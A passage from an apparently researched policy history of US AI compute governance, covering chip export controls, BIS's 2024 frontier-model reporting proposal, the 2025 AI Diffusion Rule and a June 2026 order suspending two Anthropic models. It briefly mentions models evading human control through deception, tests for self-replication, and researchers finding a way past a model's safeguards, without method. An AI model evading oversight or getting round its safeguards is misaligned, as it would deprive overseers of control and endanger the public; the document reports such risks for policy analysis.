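Critics often present the controls as a safety idea that was repurposed. According to *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay in The Cairo Review, compute governance became popular among researchers worried about advanced AI in general, including the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark, who worked on the 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. In its account, concern about misuse by anyone became concern about China in 2021 and 2022. The essay attributes much of this shift to former staff of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, who had joined the White House and the Commerce Department and influenced Sullivan. It notes that Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with work on AI risk, was also a major donor to CSET.

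The early papers fit the first half of this account. Bostrom's work on openness in AI development examined the effects of sharing research, code and models, regardless of who shared them. The 2018 report covered criminals and terrorists as well as repressive governments. So China was not the only concern at first, though hostile states were always among the possible threats.

The dates fit less well, because the focus on China began before 2021. In a 2020 paper, Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn of CSET argued that democracies should restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to keep China dependent on them for advanced chips. Flynn had previously worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed.

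Jason Matheny had also worked at the Oxford institute. He founded CSET in 2019, joined the White House in 2021 as a senior adviser on technology and national security, and left in mid-2022, before the rule came out. Chhabra and Buchanan also came to the White House from CSET, and Khan joined the NSC staff. People who knew the AI-safety world were close to the decision.

But this does not show that the researchers supplied the motive. McGuire's background was in nuclear arms control, including negotiations with Russia. Estevez had spent his career at the Defense Department, where he became its second most senior weapons buyer. The Huawei rule came from Trump officials worried about 5G networks. These people had their own reasons to restrict China's access to chips. The researchers could add the argument that compute would decide who led in AI, and therefore that AI chips were the right thing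 to control.

Outside government, compute governance kept its wider meaning, as in the work of Egan, Heim and Sastry. Officials adopted the part they could enforce at the border, and the rest remained a proposal.

Supporters of the controls can reply that the purpose never changed, because keeping compute from an authoritarian state is a way to reduce risk. A government that uses AI for mass surveillance, and might use it for cyberattacks or to design weapons, is among the most dangerous users of a model. A large lead might also give American developers time to be careful. And if only a few countries can build the most powerful systems, it may be easier to agree on limits, as happened with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

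This reply is reasonable about misuse by the Chinese state but weaker on accidents. A lead helps with safety only if developers use the time for safety work, and the October rule did nothing to make them do so. Neither Sullivan nor Estevez defended the policy that autumn as a way to gain time for safety work. The Cairo Review adds that competition can itself make AI development more dangerous, and cites a 2017 warning from Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes", though Amodei later came to support the chip controls.

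### The three questions

China was the target before BIS started work on the rule. The Huawei measures, the White House group and Sullivan's 2021 speech all came first. The administration also chose a head of BIS to suit the policy. Estevez said that Raimondo had recruited him partly because he looked at exports from a national-security perspective, and that he was not an export-control lawyer. The argument for a tilt depends on an agency's staff bending a new policy towards their old habits, but here the administration brought in someone from the Pentagon to make the agency focus more on security. When a researcher asked whether he considered the damage to China's economy, Estevez said that national security would override it, and put this down to his years at the Defense Department.

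There is no sign that anyone requested a rule about safety, so BIS's legal tools cannot have turned such a request into a rule about China. The tools did affect the details, including the reliance on destination, the gap for cloud services and the lack of prior comment. The voting procedure for the Entity List could have a longer effect. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can block a removal. This makes restrictions on companies easier to impose than to lift, whoever is President, though the procedure does not apply to the limits on chips.

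Another body would probably have imposed much the same controls. The departments on that committee approved the changes for the 28 Chinese organisations, and the Defense Department, which has complained to GAO about BIS removing conditions from licences, might well have been stricter. A safety agency might have asked American companies to test the models they trained on the same chips, in addition to the controls on China, but no such agency existed at the time. NIST's AI Safety Institute dates from November 2023, after BIS had issued its first major revision of the chip rule.

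## The frontier-model reporting rule proposed in 2024

The October 2022 controls did not restrict which models US laboratories could train. A year later, President Biden told the Commerce Department to start asking those laboratories what they were training and how they had tested it, and the department assigned this work to BIS. This is the clearest case of officials placing domestic safety oversight inside the export-control agency.

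### What the President ordered

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" development and use of AI. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require companies to report on any "dual-use foundation model" they were developing or planned to develop. The Secretary also had to require anyone with a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power.

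The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a general-purpose AI model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health and safety. Its three examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. The last example concerns the AI system's own behaviour and would matter as much even if no foreigner ever used the model.

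Companies had to report on three subjects:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from attack
- who held the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training that let whoever has them run the model, and how the company guarded them
- the results of red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately looking for dangerous abilities or failures, and what the company had done about them

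On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as building or planning such models. By September, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Commerce had collected initial responses from major AI developers and compute providers. The Defense Production Act keeps the replies confidential, so outsiders can't judge what BIS learned. But Biden had asked for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide.

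### How the reporting would have worked

BIS published its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024 and gave the public a month to comment. It had allowed no such chance before the chip controls took effect. The new duty would have applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and to any individual in the United States. They would have had to email BIS every quarter if, within the next six months, they planned to do either of these things:

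- train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations
- acquire or build a cluster that could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, with its machines linked by a network faster than 300 gigabits per second

The two thresholds fit together. A cluster exactly at the second threshold, running at full speed, would reach the first in

10²⁶ operations ÷ 10²⁰ operations per second = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

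Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum speed, and at a third of that speed the same training run would take about five weeks. The cluster threshold equals between 50,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the number format used to count operations. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them wealthy technology firms. It also noted that the threshold for training runs was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models then in use.

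Each threshold could cover activity that the other did not. A cluster with a tenth of the computing power that triggered reporting could still finish a 10²⁶-operation run in about four months at full speed, and the developer would have to report the run. A cloud company would have to report a cluster above the threshold even if it never trained a model. With both sets of reports, BIS could have noticed a huge new cluster that matched no declared training run and asked who was using it.

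Suppose our laboratory in Texas had decided in March to start a large run in September.

1. It would notify BIS by 15 April, in an email covering its plans up to 15 October.
2. BIS would send it questions, and the laboratory would have 30 days to answer.
3. If the answers were incomplete, it would have 14 days to correct them. If BIS wanted something clarified, it would have seven.
4. It would keep notifying BIS every quarter while it had anything to report. After that it would have to confirm, for seven quarters in a row, that it had nothing.

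Under this schedule, a laboratory that decided on 16 April to begin training at once could finish by early June but would not have to tell BIS until 15 July. IAPS, an AI policy think tank, made a similar point about sudden breakthroughs in its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* and recommended that BIS be able to request reports between the quarterly dates.

The rule would not have let BIS delay a training run, block a release, or require anyone to test a model. Companies would have had to report the results of their red-teaming, so a company that did none would have had little to report. Bullock (2024), of the Institute for Law & AI, still argued for the rule's importance in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, pointing out that laboratories' existing promises to share safety information were voluntary and vague. Under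 the rule, BIS would choose the questions and companies would have to answer them.

### Safety questions and military reasons

BIS kept all three subjects from the order, almost word for word, and added a fourth, covering other information about a model's "safety and reliability" or about risks to national security. In its summary of the order, BIS lists this fourth subject as if Biden had asked for it, but the order has only three. BIS also reserved the right to ask about anything else, since its questions "may not be limited to" the listed subjects. BIS would hardly have begun by widening the safety questions if it had wanted to turn a safety duty into a contest with China.

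BIS's reasons were much more military. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers already used AI models, and that the "defense industrial base" (the companies that supply the armed forces) would need dual-use foundation models to stay competitive with other countries. It then tied each kind of information to that need.

| What companies would report | Main reason BIS gave for wanting it |
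|---|---|
| Training plans and large clusters | To see whether the government should stimulate the development of models |
| Protection of training and model weights | To see which models are secure enough for products essential to national defence |
| Tests of safety and reliability | To see which models defence suppliers can use without dangerous accidents |
| Dangerous abilities found in red-teaming | To prepare defence suppliers for hostile uses of AI, and to see whether safeguards against theft and misuse are adequate |

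Word counts give a similar picture. The proposal uses "safety" ten times and "defense industrial base" nine times. It mentions "foreign adversaries" twice, both times next to "non-state actors", and never mentions China. The count for "safety" slightly overstates how much the proposal discusses safety, because one of the ten mentions is about keeping companies' data safe and two are in the definition of a dual-use foundation model.

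Counts like these are crude, since officials can write about a rival without naming it. BIS said American defence suppliers had to "remain internationally competitive", and the first use it gave for the information was deciding whether to encourage more AI development. A regulator concerned only with safety would probably not list that use first. In its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), BIS described safe and secure models as imperative for national defence and for "furthering America's technological leadership", which is close to the wording of its mission statement.

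The Defense Production Act required BIS to connect the rule to national defence, but the connection did not have to be military. The Act's definition of national defence has grown to include homeland security, energy and the protection of critical infrastructure, which Biden's order also mentioned. When BIS quoted the definition, it stopped before the words about protecting infrastructure. It could have argued that an unreliable model might damage a power grid or a water system, which would have been closer to the order's purpose.

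This emphasis may reflect habit, since BIS carries out surveys at the request of bodies such as the Defense Department, the armed forces and NASA, and its staff know how to write for them. It may also reflect legal caution. Prominent Republicans had said for months that the reporting duty was illegal, and government lawyers expecting a lawsuit would want to stay close to the Act's traditional purpose. Caution seems the more likely explanation, though both could easily have played a part.

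### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Congress had not passed an AI law, so Biden relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for BIS's existing surveys. BIS planned to collect the new reports under the paperwork clearance it already held for those surveys.

Critics replied that this stretched an emergency law. Congress passed the Act during the Korean War, when the government needed factories to produce military goods. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian group that campaigns against the use of emergency powers, asked BIS to withdraw the rule. It argued that AI was not an emergency, that the reporting would go on indefinitely, and that companies would have to put valuable secrets at risk. Bullock recalls that President George H.W. Bush made a similar objection in 1992. After signing a renewal of the Act, Bush said that using section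 705 in peacetime to collect industrial data would intrude on the owners and employees of American businesses.

Bullock agreed that BIS was using the Act in a new way. Until then, officials had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies that ended in a long report. But he argued that the Act does not forbid continuous surveys or limit the government to encouraging military production. Congress had written section 705 in broad terms and widened the meaning of national defence several times. Presidents of both parties had used the Act for other purposes, such as getting natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–2001 and preventing Chinese companies from buying American semiconductor firms.

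His argument from the wording is stronger than his examples. The government sent gas to California under powers over supply contracts and blocked the semiconductor deals under a part of the Act on foreign investment, so neither example shows how far section 705 goes. Section 705 covers information needed to administer the Act, including studies of industry's ability to "support the national defense". A judge could reasonably have asked whether quarterly reports on a model's ability to copy itself were such a study. BIS would have had more trouble answering that question if it had presented the rule more openly as general AI safety regulation.

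No court had to decide whether the rule was lawful. Bullock thought that only a company covered by the rule could realistically sue, and none of the leading laboratories seemed to want to.

### What people told BIS

None of the laboratories that submitted comments objected to compulsory reporting itself, according to Bullock, who read their submissions. Anthropic asked for reports every six months, more time to answer questions, clearer definitions and secure handling of the data. OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it for the "sole purpose" of ensuring the availability of safe, reliable and effective AI.

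OpenAI's request to limit the questions to national security would have made it easier for a company to withhold information about other kinds of harm. But its request to limit how BIS could use the answers would have stopped the agency from using them to design export controls, for example.

The law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2024) wrote that the proposed rule would not itself restrict anything, but that the information collected could lead to further regulation of "cross-border AI-related activities". Freshfields, another firm, thought the reports might become the basis for new export controls. Neither firm claimed to know what BIS intended. Their warnings rest on the ordinary expectation that an agency will use new information in its existing work, which is one way the choice of agency could matter.

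Trade groups mostly complained about the workload. CCIA (2024), which represents technology companies, supported the goal of safe and reliable models and asked for annual or semi-annual reports. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) disputed BIS's estimate that the rule would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. Split among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, which the Chamber gave as the maximum. It is actually the minimum, because with fewer companies each one's share would be larger. The Chamber's members thought the estimate was too low, since the reports would need work from engineers, testers, business forecasters and lawyers.

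Groups concerned with AI safety welcomed the rule. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, said in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) that the rule would give the government "critical visibility" into the largest models and clusters. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, Chaudhry (2024), writing for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, asked for fuller reporting of red-teaming and safety practices, and a chip registry.

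Several of these groups appealed to BIS's national-security mission. Chaudhry asked for a confidential channel through which employees could report information "vital to the national defense". In its *Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, Encode Justice, a youth movement for safe and equitable AI, supported the rule partly on the grounds of national security and leading the AI race. People who want something from an agency naturally appeal to its mission, and these groups may have believed what they wrote. But if every safety proposal has to go through BIS, supporters have a reason to present their proposals as defence measures, and officials will hear fewer other arguments.

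### Where the information would have gone

Biden gave the task of collecting the reports to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department soon also housed NIST's AI Safety Institute. The proposal does not discuss whether anyone other than BIS should hold the reports. It says only that the Secretary's survey powers had already been delegated to BIS, which suggests that officials followed an existing arrangement and may never have separately chosen BIS.

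The institute had the most obvious use for red-teaming results, because it was developing ways to test frontier models and had signed voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Yet the proposal describes no way for the reports to reach it. The order had said companies should report red-teaming based on guidance from NIST. BIS left out the reference to NIST when it restated this duty in its summary and in the text of the rule.

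The law may explain some of this. Section 705 forbids the government to publish or disclose confidential answers unless the President decides that withholding them would harm national defence. But BIS regularly carries out surveys for other agencies and adds questions to suit them, so it should have been able to treat the institute as a partner. IAPS asked BIS to write clear rules on when to share safety-critical reports with other bodies, and suggested that BIS might eventually act as a clearing house for them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, asked BIS in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) to align its threshold with the institute's approach, which focused on what models could do.

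Officials may have planned to settle this privately or in the final rule, but leaving it out of the proposal was still a serious mistake. BIS had staff who could judge a chip shipment, while the people trained to interpret a test for self-replication worked elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

### A rule about foreign customers

In the same week as the January survey, BIS proposed an AI rule that did target foreigners. It addressed the gap that let a Chinese company rent chips in a Texas data centre. American cloud companies would have had to check the identity of their foreign customers, much as Egan and Heim had suggested in 2023, and tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The legal basis was a national emergency over malicious cyber activity by foreigners, and the AI part of the proposal came from the same section of Biden's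 order as the reporting duty. According to CSET, BIS had expressed concern in its October 2023 update of the chip controls that Chinese organisations could use cloud services to train models that would help modernise China's armed forces. Two CSET researchers, Feldgoise and Dohmen, supported the identity checks but advised BIS to hold back on monitoring AI models until it had persuaded allies to adopt similar rules. The January proposal required reports only on foreign customers, whereas the September proposal required them for training runs of 10²⁶ operations, whoever the customer was.

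### After the order

Bullock predicted in October 2024 that mandatory reporting would remain unless the next administration dropped it. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked Biden's order. Three days later he told officials to review everything the government had done under it, and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with a new policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance".

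The agency's spring 2025 agenda, drawn up under Trump, still listed the proposal among rules at the final stage, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025). Commerce withdrew two other export-control proposals in the same agenda, but this one is not in the list of withdrawals compiled by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It is also not among the rules Commerce had completed by the end of September 2025, as listed in the government's *Regulatory Reform Report*.

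By autumn 2025 BIS had neither finished the rule nor formally withdrawn it, and no company had ever filed a quarterly report. The rule's listing on the agency's agenda is weak evidence that anyone still meant to issue it, because agencies often leave dormant proposals there. Section 705 did not depend on Biden's order, so BIS could in principle have continued. But the draft cited the order as part of its legal authority and took its questions and definitions from it, so officials would have had to rewrite much of the text.

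### China, the statute and the alternatives

This case counts against the simplest version of the argument that putting compute governance in BIS tilted policy toward rivalry with China. The White House was already competing with China when it wrote the order, but it used the reporting duty to have Commerce collect safety information about American companies. BIS asked about biological weapons, model safety and whether models could copy themselves, rather than writing a rule about foreign buyers. It did so under Alan Estevez, the same agency head who had defended the chip controls on national security grounds.

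The Defense Production Act affected the rule's purpose more than its questions. BIS presented red-teaming results as a guide to what defence suppliers could safely use, and it dropped the link to NIST. Either change might have mattered later, when officials had to decide who could read the reports and how to respond to a worrying one. Because the rule never took effect, nobody knows what they would have decided.

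One small sign of what the law firms expected came in January 2025, when BIS issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of advanced models. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes that the rule used a compute threshold that Biden's order had also adopted. A safety threshold had thus moved into export control, but this does not show that BIS used the survey replies to write the rule, since the threshold had been public since 2023.

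Another agency would probably have asked companies much the same questions, because the executive order set out most of them. The AI Safety Institute would have been better placed to understand the answers and ask for better tests, but it would have needed the President or the Secretary of Commerce to give it the survey power, and it would still have had to explain how the reports related to national defence. Moving the reporting to another agency would not have saved the rule either, because the duty to report came from an executive order that the next President could cancel. *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for AI safety laws, identified this weakness in October 2024. It supported the rule and urged Congress to authorise the reporting explicitly.

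## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

The reporting proposal never took effect, but BIS did finish a much larger rule before President Biden left office. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, was issued on 13 January 2025. It set the terms on which nearly every country could buy advanced AI chips and brought AI model weights under export control for the first time. It was an interim final rule, which becomes binding before the public has commented, though companies had until 15 May to comply.

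The rule grew out of a licensing bottleneck. In 2023 BIS had extended its chip controls beyond China to several other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, because officials feared that Chinese organisations would get chips or rent computing power there. According to Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025), the Emirati company G42 got access to Nvidia chips only after months of negotiation, in which it gave up its investments in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner. Officials liked the result but could not negotiate every deal this way, so they tried to write the same terms into a general rule.

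### Three groups of countries

BIS required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most powerful closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private), anywhere in the world. The exceptions and review policies depended on the destination and on where the buyer's parent company had its headquarters.

| Group | Advanced chips | Controlled weights |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 favoured partners, such as Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan | No licence for companies based in the group | No licence for companies based in the group, if they stored the weights securely |
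| Most of the world, including India, Poland, Malaysia and the UAE | Approval likely up to a national cap, refusal above it | Presumption of denial for local companies |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

BIS set the national cap for 2025 to 2027 at 790 million units of total processing performance, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security.

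Large cloud companies from the favoured group could apply for a single "universal" approval to build data centres in most of the world. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their advanced computing power inside the group and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. The law firm Gibson Dunn noted in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) that export regulations had never before restricted where companies keep their computing power.

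The weights control covered closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. No existing model had reached that level, according to the Carnegie Endowment. BIS exempted models with published weights and closed models less capable than the best published one, so the threshold would rise as open models improved. A developer unsure whether its model was covered could rely on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute or the Energy Department, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. BIS had given the institute no such role in its reporting proposal four months earlier.

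### A Malaysian data centre under the rule

Suppose our Malaysian data-centre company had wanted 60,000 chips as fast as the H100 at the start of 2026. The operative text of BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) sets out the company's duties.

1. **It checks whether the order is small enough to need no licence.** Any one buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive about 1,700 such chips a year after certifying that it had not gone over the limit. An order for 60,000 is far too big.

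2. **It considers an ordinary licence.** BIS would presume approval only until Malaysia reached its cap of 50,000 chips, which every buyer without special status had to share. This order would break the cap even if nobody else in the country had bought a chip.

3. **It applies to become a "national validated end user".** This status came with its own allowance, which did not count against Malaysia's. The allowance rose each quarter, from about 40,000 chips in early 2025 to 120,000 in early 2026 and 320,000 in 2027, so the order would now fit.

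4. **It explains itself to BIS.** The application had to describe any business ties to the Chinese government or armed forces, list current and potential customers, and show how the company would prove that the chips had stayed in Malaysia. One suggested method was to time how long signals took to travel between the data centre and secure servers nearby. The Malaysian government might also have to give assurances. The rule was unclear about this, since one passage says only that officials "may" seek them and another makes an agreement between the two governments a condition of eligibility.

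5. **It meets the security conditions and keeps reporting.** Twice a year the company would send BIS an inventory of its chips and a list of its customers. BIS could inspect its records and its buildings, and could withdraw its status.

The security conditions required the data centre to follow NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to the level of FedRAMP High, the strictest of the standards that cloud companies meet to serve American federal agencies. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. The server rooms could not have windows. Guards had to patrol at all hours, unless the company installed an alarm system that brought a response within 15 minutes. The operator also had to follow the National Security Agency's advice on deploying AI systems securely, and have procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

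The company also had to be free of Chinese control or influence and stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese makers. It could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, army or intelligence services, and people who had worked for Chinese companies needed extra vetting. The same conditions applied to links with Russia, Iran and the other embargoed countries. Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet the main standards for buildings, computers and staff.

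Even with all this, the Malaysian company would have needed separate permission to train a model above the weights threshold. It also could not have kept controlled weights in a data centre that it both owned and ran, because outside the favoured group BIS allowed those weights only in facilities that a company from the group owned or operated.

The rules on storing weights therefore applied mainly to American and allied cloud companies. They had to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to them. If someone could extract the full weights through a connection in six months or less, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For example, if a model's weights fill one terabyte, six months is about 15.8 million seconds, and the limit works out at

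10¹² bytes ÷ 1.58 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 63,000 bytes per second.

A popular chatbot easily sends out more text than that, so its operator would have needed the narrow interface.

### China, leadership and weapons

One reason officials gave for the rule was rivalry with China. BIS said Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover. In the press release *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

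The US wanted to stay ahead of friendly countries as well as China. According to Gibson Dunn, BIS explained that the allowances for approved operators in the middle group would leave them about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models. Those limits would have applied even to a Malaysian or Polish company with no connection to China.

BIS also gave reasons that would hold even if the United States had no rival. It warned that AI models could help people without expert knowledge make chemical or biological weapons, and cited a Homeland Security finding that this applied to "both state and non-state actors". It also mentioned cyberattacks and mass surveillance. In October 2022 BIS had mentioned misuse only by states, so its reasons had moved some way towards the safety frame. Neither the press release nor the fact sheet mentions accidents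 or AI systems that escape human control.

Theft of model weights is partly a danger of each kind. Anyone who steals a model's weights, whether a Chinese intelligence officer or a criminal gang, can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The White House described the danger as "illicit adversary access".

The rule's exemptions are a better guide to its priorities than the stated reasons. It did not control open models, so a terrorist who wanted help with a pathogen could download one. It also exempted closed models no better than the open ones. There was a sound argument for this, since restricting something everyone already has achieves nothing. But it meant the threshold measured how far ahead of the public a model was, not how dangerous it was. If someone had published a model that could design pathogens, BIS would have stopped controlling closed models that were no better at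 other tasks.

### What the data-centre conditions protected

The conditions protected chips and weights from outsiders much more than they protected the public from unsafe models. BIS listed 19 guidelines for approved operators, and only one was mainly about harm to other people. It made the operator responsible for ensuring that nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or weapons programmes covered by export law. The duty to log how customers used the system might also have helped catch dangerous uses. No guideline required anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, limit what it would do for users, or report an accident.

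BIS had a fair reason not to require testing from a Malaysian data-centre operator, which would be hosting other people's models and has no special knowledge of how they behave. The omission is harder to excuse for model weights, because BIS was licensing them directly and the companies exporting them were often the developers. It could have made testing a condition of the exemption for American and allied companies, as it did with secure storage. It had already attached human-rights conditions to the approval of data centres, so it did not think export law limited it to security requirements.

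Secure storage still has some value for safety, because anyone who steals a model's weights can retrain it and undo the developer's work testing it and training it to refuse dangerous requests. The rule also set the first binding American standards for protecting the weights of the most powerful models. But those standards applied when weights went abroad. A laboratory that kept its model in the United States and did not seek approval to build elsewhere had no security conditions to meet, although a thief could do just as much harm with its weights.

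### Objections and the defenders' answer

Chipmakers attacked the rule hardest. NVIDIA called it a "200+ page regulatory morass" drafted in secret and said that, despite its "anti-China" label, it would do nothing for American security. The company also complained that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming PCs, which was misleading because an exception let sellers ship chips not designed or marketed for data centres to anyone except buyers in embargoed countries and companies from those countries. Virtualization Review's *Nvidia Blasts Biden AI Move, Lauds Trump Actions* (2025) reports that trade groups for chip designers and toolmakers wrote to Biden in protest. Oracle, which sells cloud computing, called the rule the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry.

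These companies stood to lose sales, but they also argued that most of the world would turn to Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent if Washington made American chips hard to buy. Biden's officials replied that China could not yet supply enough advanced chips for itself, let alone export many, and that Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced chips.

Allies objected to how the rule sorted countries. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) reports that 17 of the European Union's 27 members were outside the favoured group, and that members of the European Parliament complained this split the single market. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were also outside the group. Cyprus, an EU member, was on the arms-embargo list along with China and Russia. The EU's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš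 Šefčovič* said Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an industry association, warned of tension in the transatlantic partnership.

Others doubted that containment would work. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) argued that the rule implied a two-tier world order and might have the opposite of its intended effect. Harithas (2025), in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, thought countries in the middle group might together build a modest AI industry, good enough to reduce their dependence on Washington. That would also have left more of the world's AI development outside American security standards.

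Defenders answered that the rule offered access in return for security. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* praised the approval scheme for giving companies in the middle group a reason to leave the Chinese technology ecosystem. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Matt Pottinger, a former Trump security official, supported the rule in the Wall Street Journal, and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged Biden to go ahead. Under the rule, an Emirati company that had waited months for each licence would get a quicker and more predictable procedure, while a Polish company that had needed no licence would face a cap.

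CNAS (2025) supported the rule's security aims but urged officials to match any revised rule to what they could enforce. Enforcement was a serious problem because BIS had a small licensing staff and was proposing to track chip totals for most countries and audit data centres around the world.

### Eighteen months on paper

In May 2025, before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It told its enforcement staff to ignore the requirements and promised a formal notice and a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). BIS had received 67 comments (BIS, 2025).

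The formal notice came eighteen months later in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule effective 19 November 2026 that removed the Diffusion Rule from the regulations and stated that BIS had never enforced it. Until then, the licence requirement for model weights remained in the regulations but BIS did not enforce it, even when Commerce restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026.

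### What export law changed

The aims of holding China back and keeping the largest possible lead came from the White House well before this rule. But the idea of leadership also appears in the 2018 export-control Act, which BIS quotes at the start of the rule. In that Act, Congress found that national security "requires that the United States maintain its leadership" in science and technology. An agency working under that law can cite American leadership as a reason for a rule, while a safety regulator would normally have to cite harm.

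Export law also determined whom the rule covered, and this supports the argument for a tilt more strongly than the earlier cases do. Officials worried about stolen model weights and about amateurs making weapons. Both dangers exist inside the United States, but export law applied to goods and weights that went abroad, so officials wrote strict security standards for overseas data centres and none for laboratories that stayed in the country. The exemption for published models also follows export law's usual treatment of published software. But BIS did not write the rule alone. The Carnegie Endowment describes a long and sometimes contentious process among several agencies, and *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025) explains the design as a way to use compute as strategic leverage over how AI spreads, an idea that did not depend on BIS.

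Another body could have written the security standards, since BIS had borrowed most of them from NIST, the National Security Agency, the federal cybersecurity agency and a Defense Department building code. In 2026 NIST drafted guidance on securing AI data centres and accepted comments until 25 September, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). But NIST cannot make a company in Malaysia follow its guidance, whereas BIS could deny it chips. If Congress had given that power to the AI Safety Institute, its staff would have had a strong reason to demand test results before a developer sent its weights abroad. But they would still have worked for the same President, whose national security adviser wanted frontier training kept in the United States.

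## The June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models

Thirteen months after BIS announced that it would drop the Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department used export law to cut off access to an AI model for the first time. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lutnick withdrew the order on 30 June.

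### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both are versions of one model, which could find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, an invitation-only scheme for organisations that defend software against attack. About 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through the scheme in early June, according to Fortune (2026).

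According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, outside organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours red-teaming the model before its launch. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic said the government had also approved the release.

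Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then warned officials that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, The Decoder reports, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, called a meeting of top White House officials. The talks lasted about 24 hours. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* reports that Cairncross, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, and that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, joined for some of the discussions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told officials that the problem was limited and specific. According to Digital Today, Bessent answered, "You're making the wrong decision."

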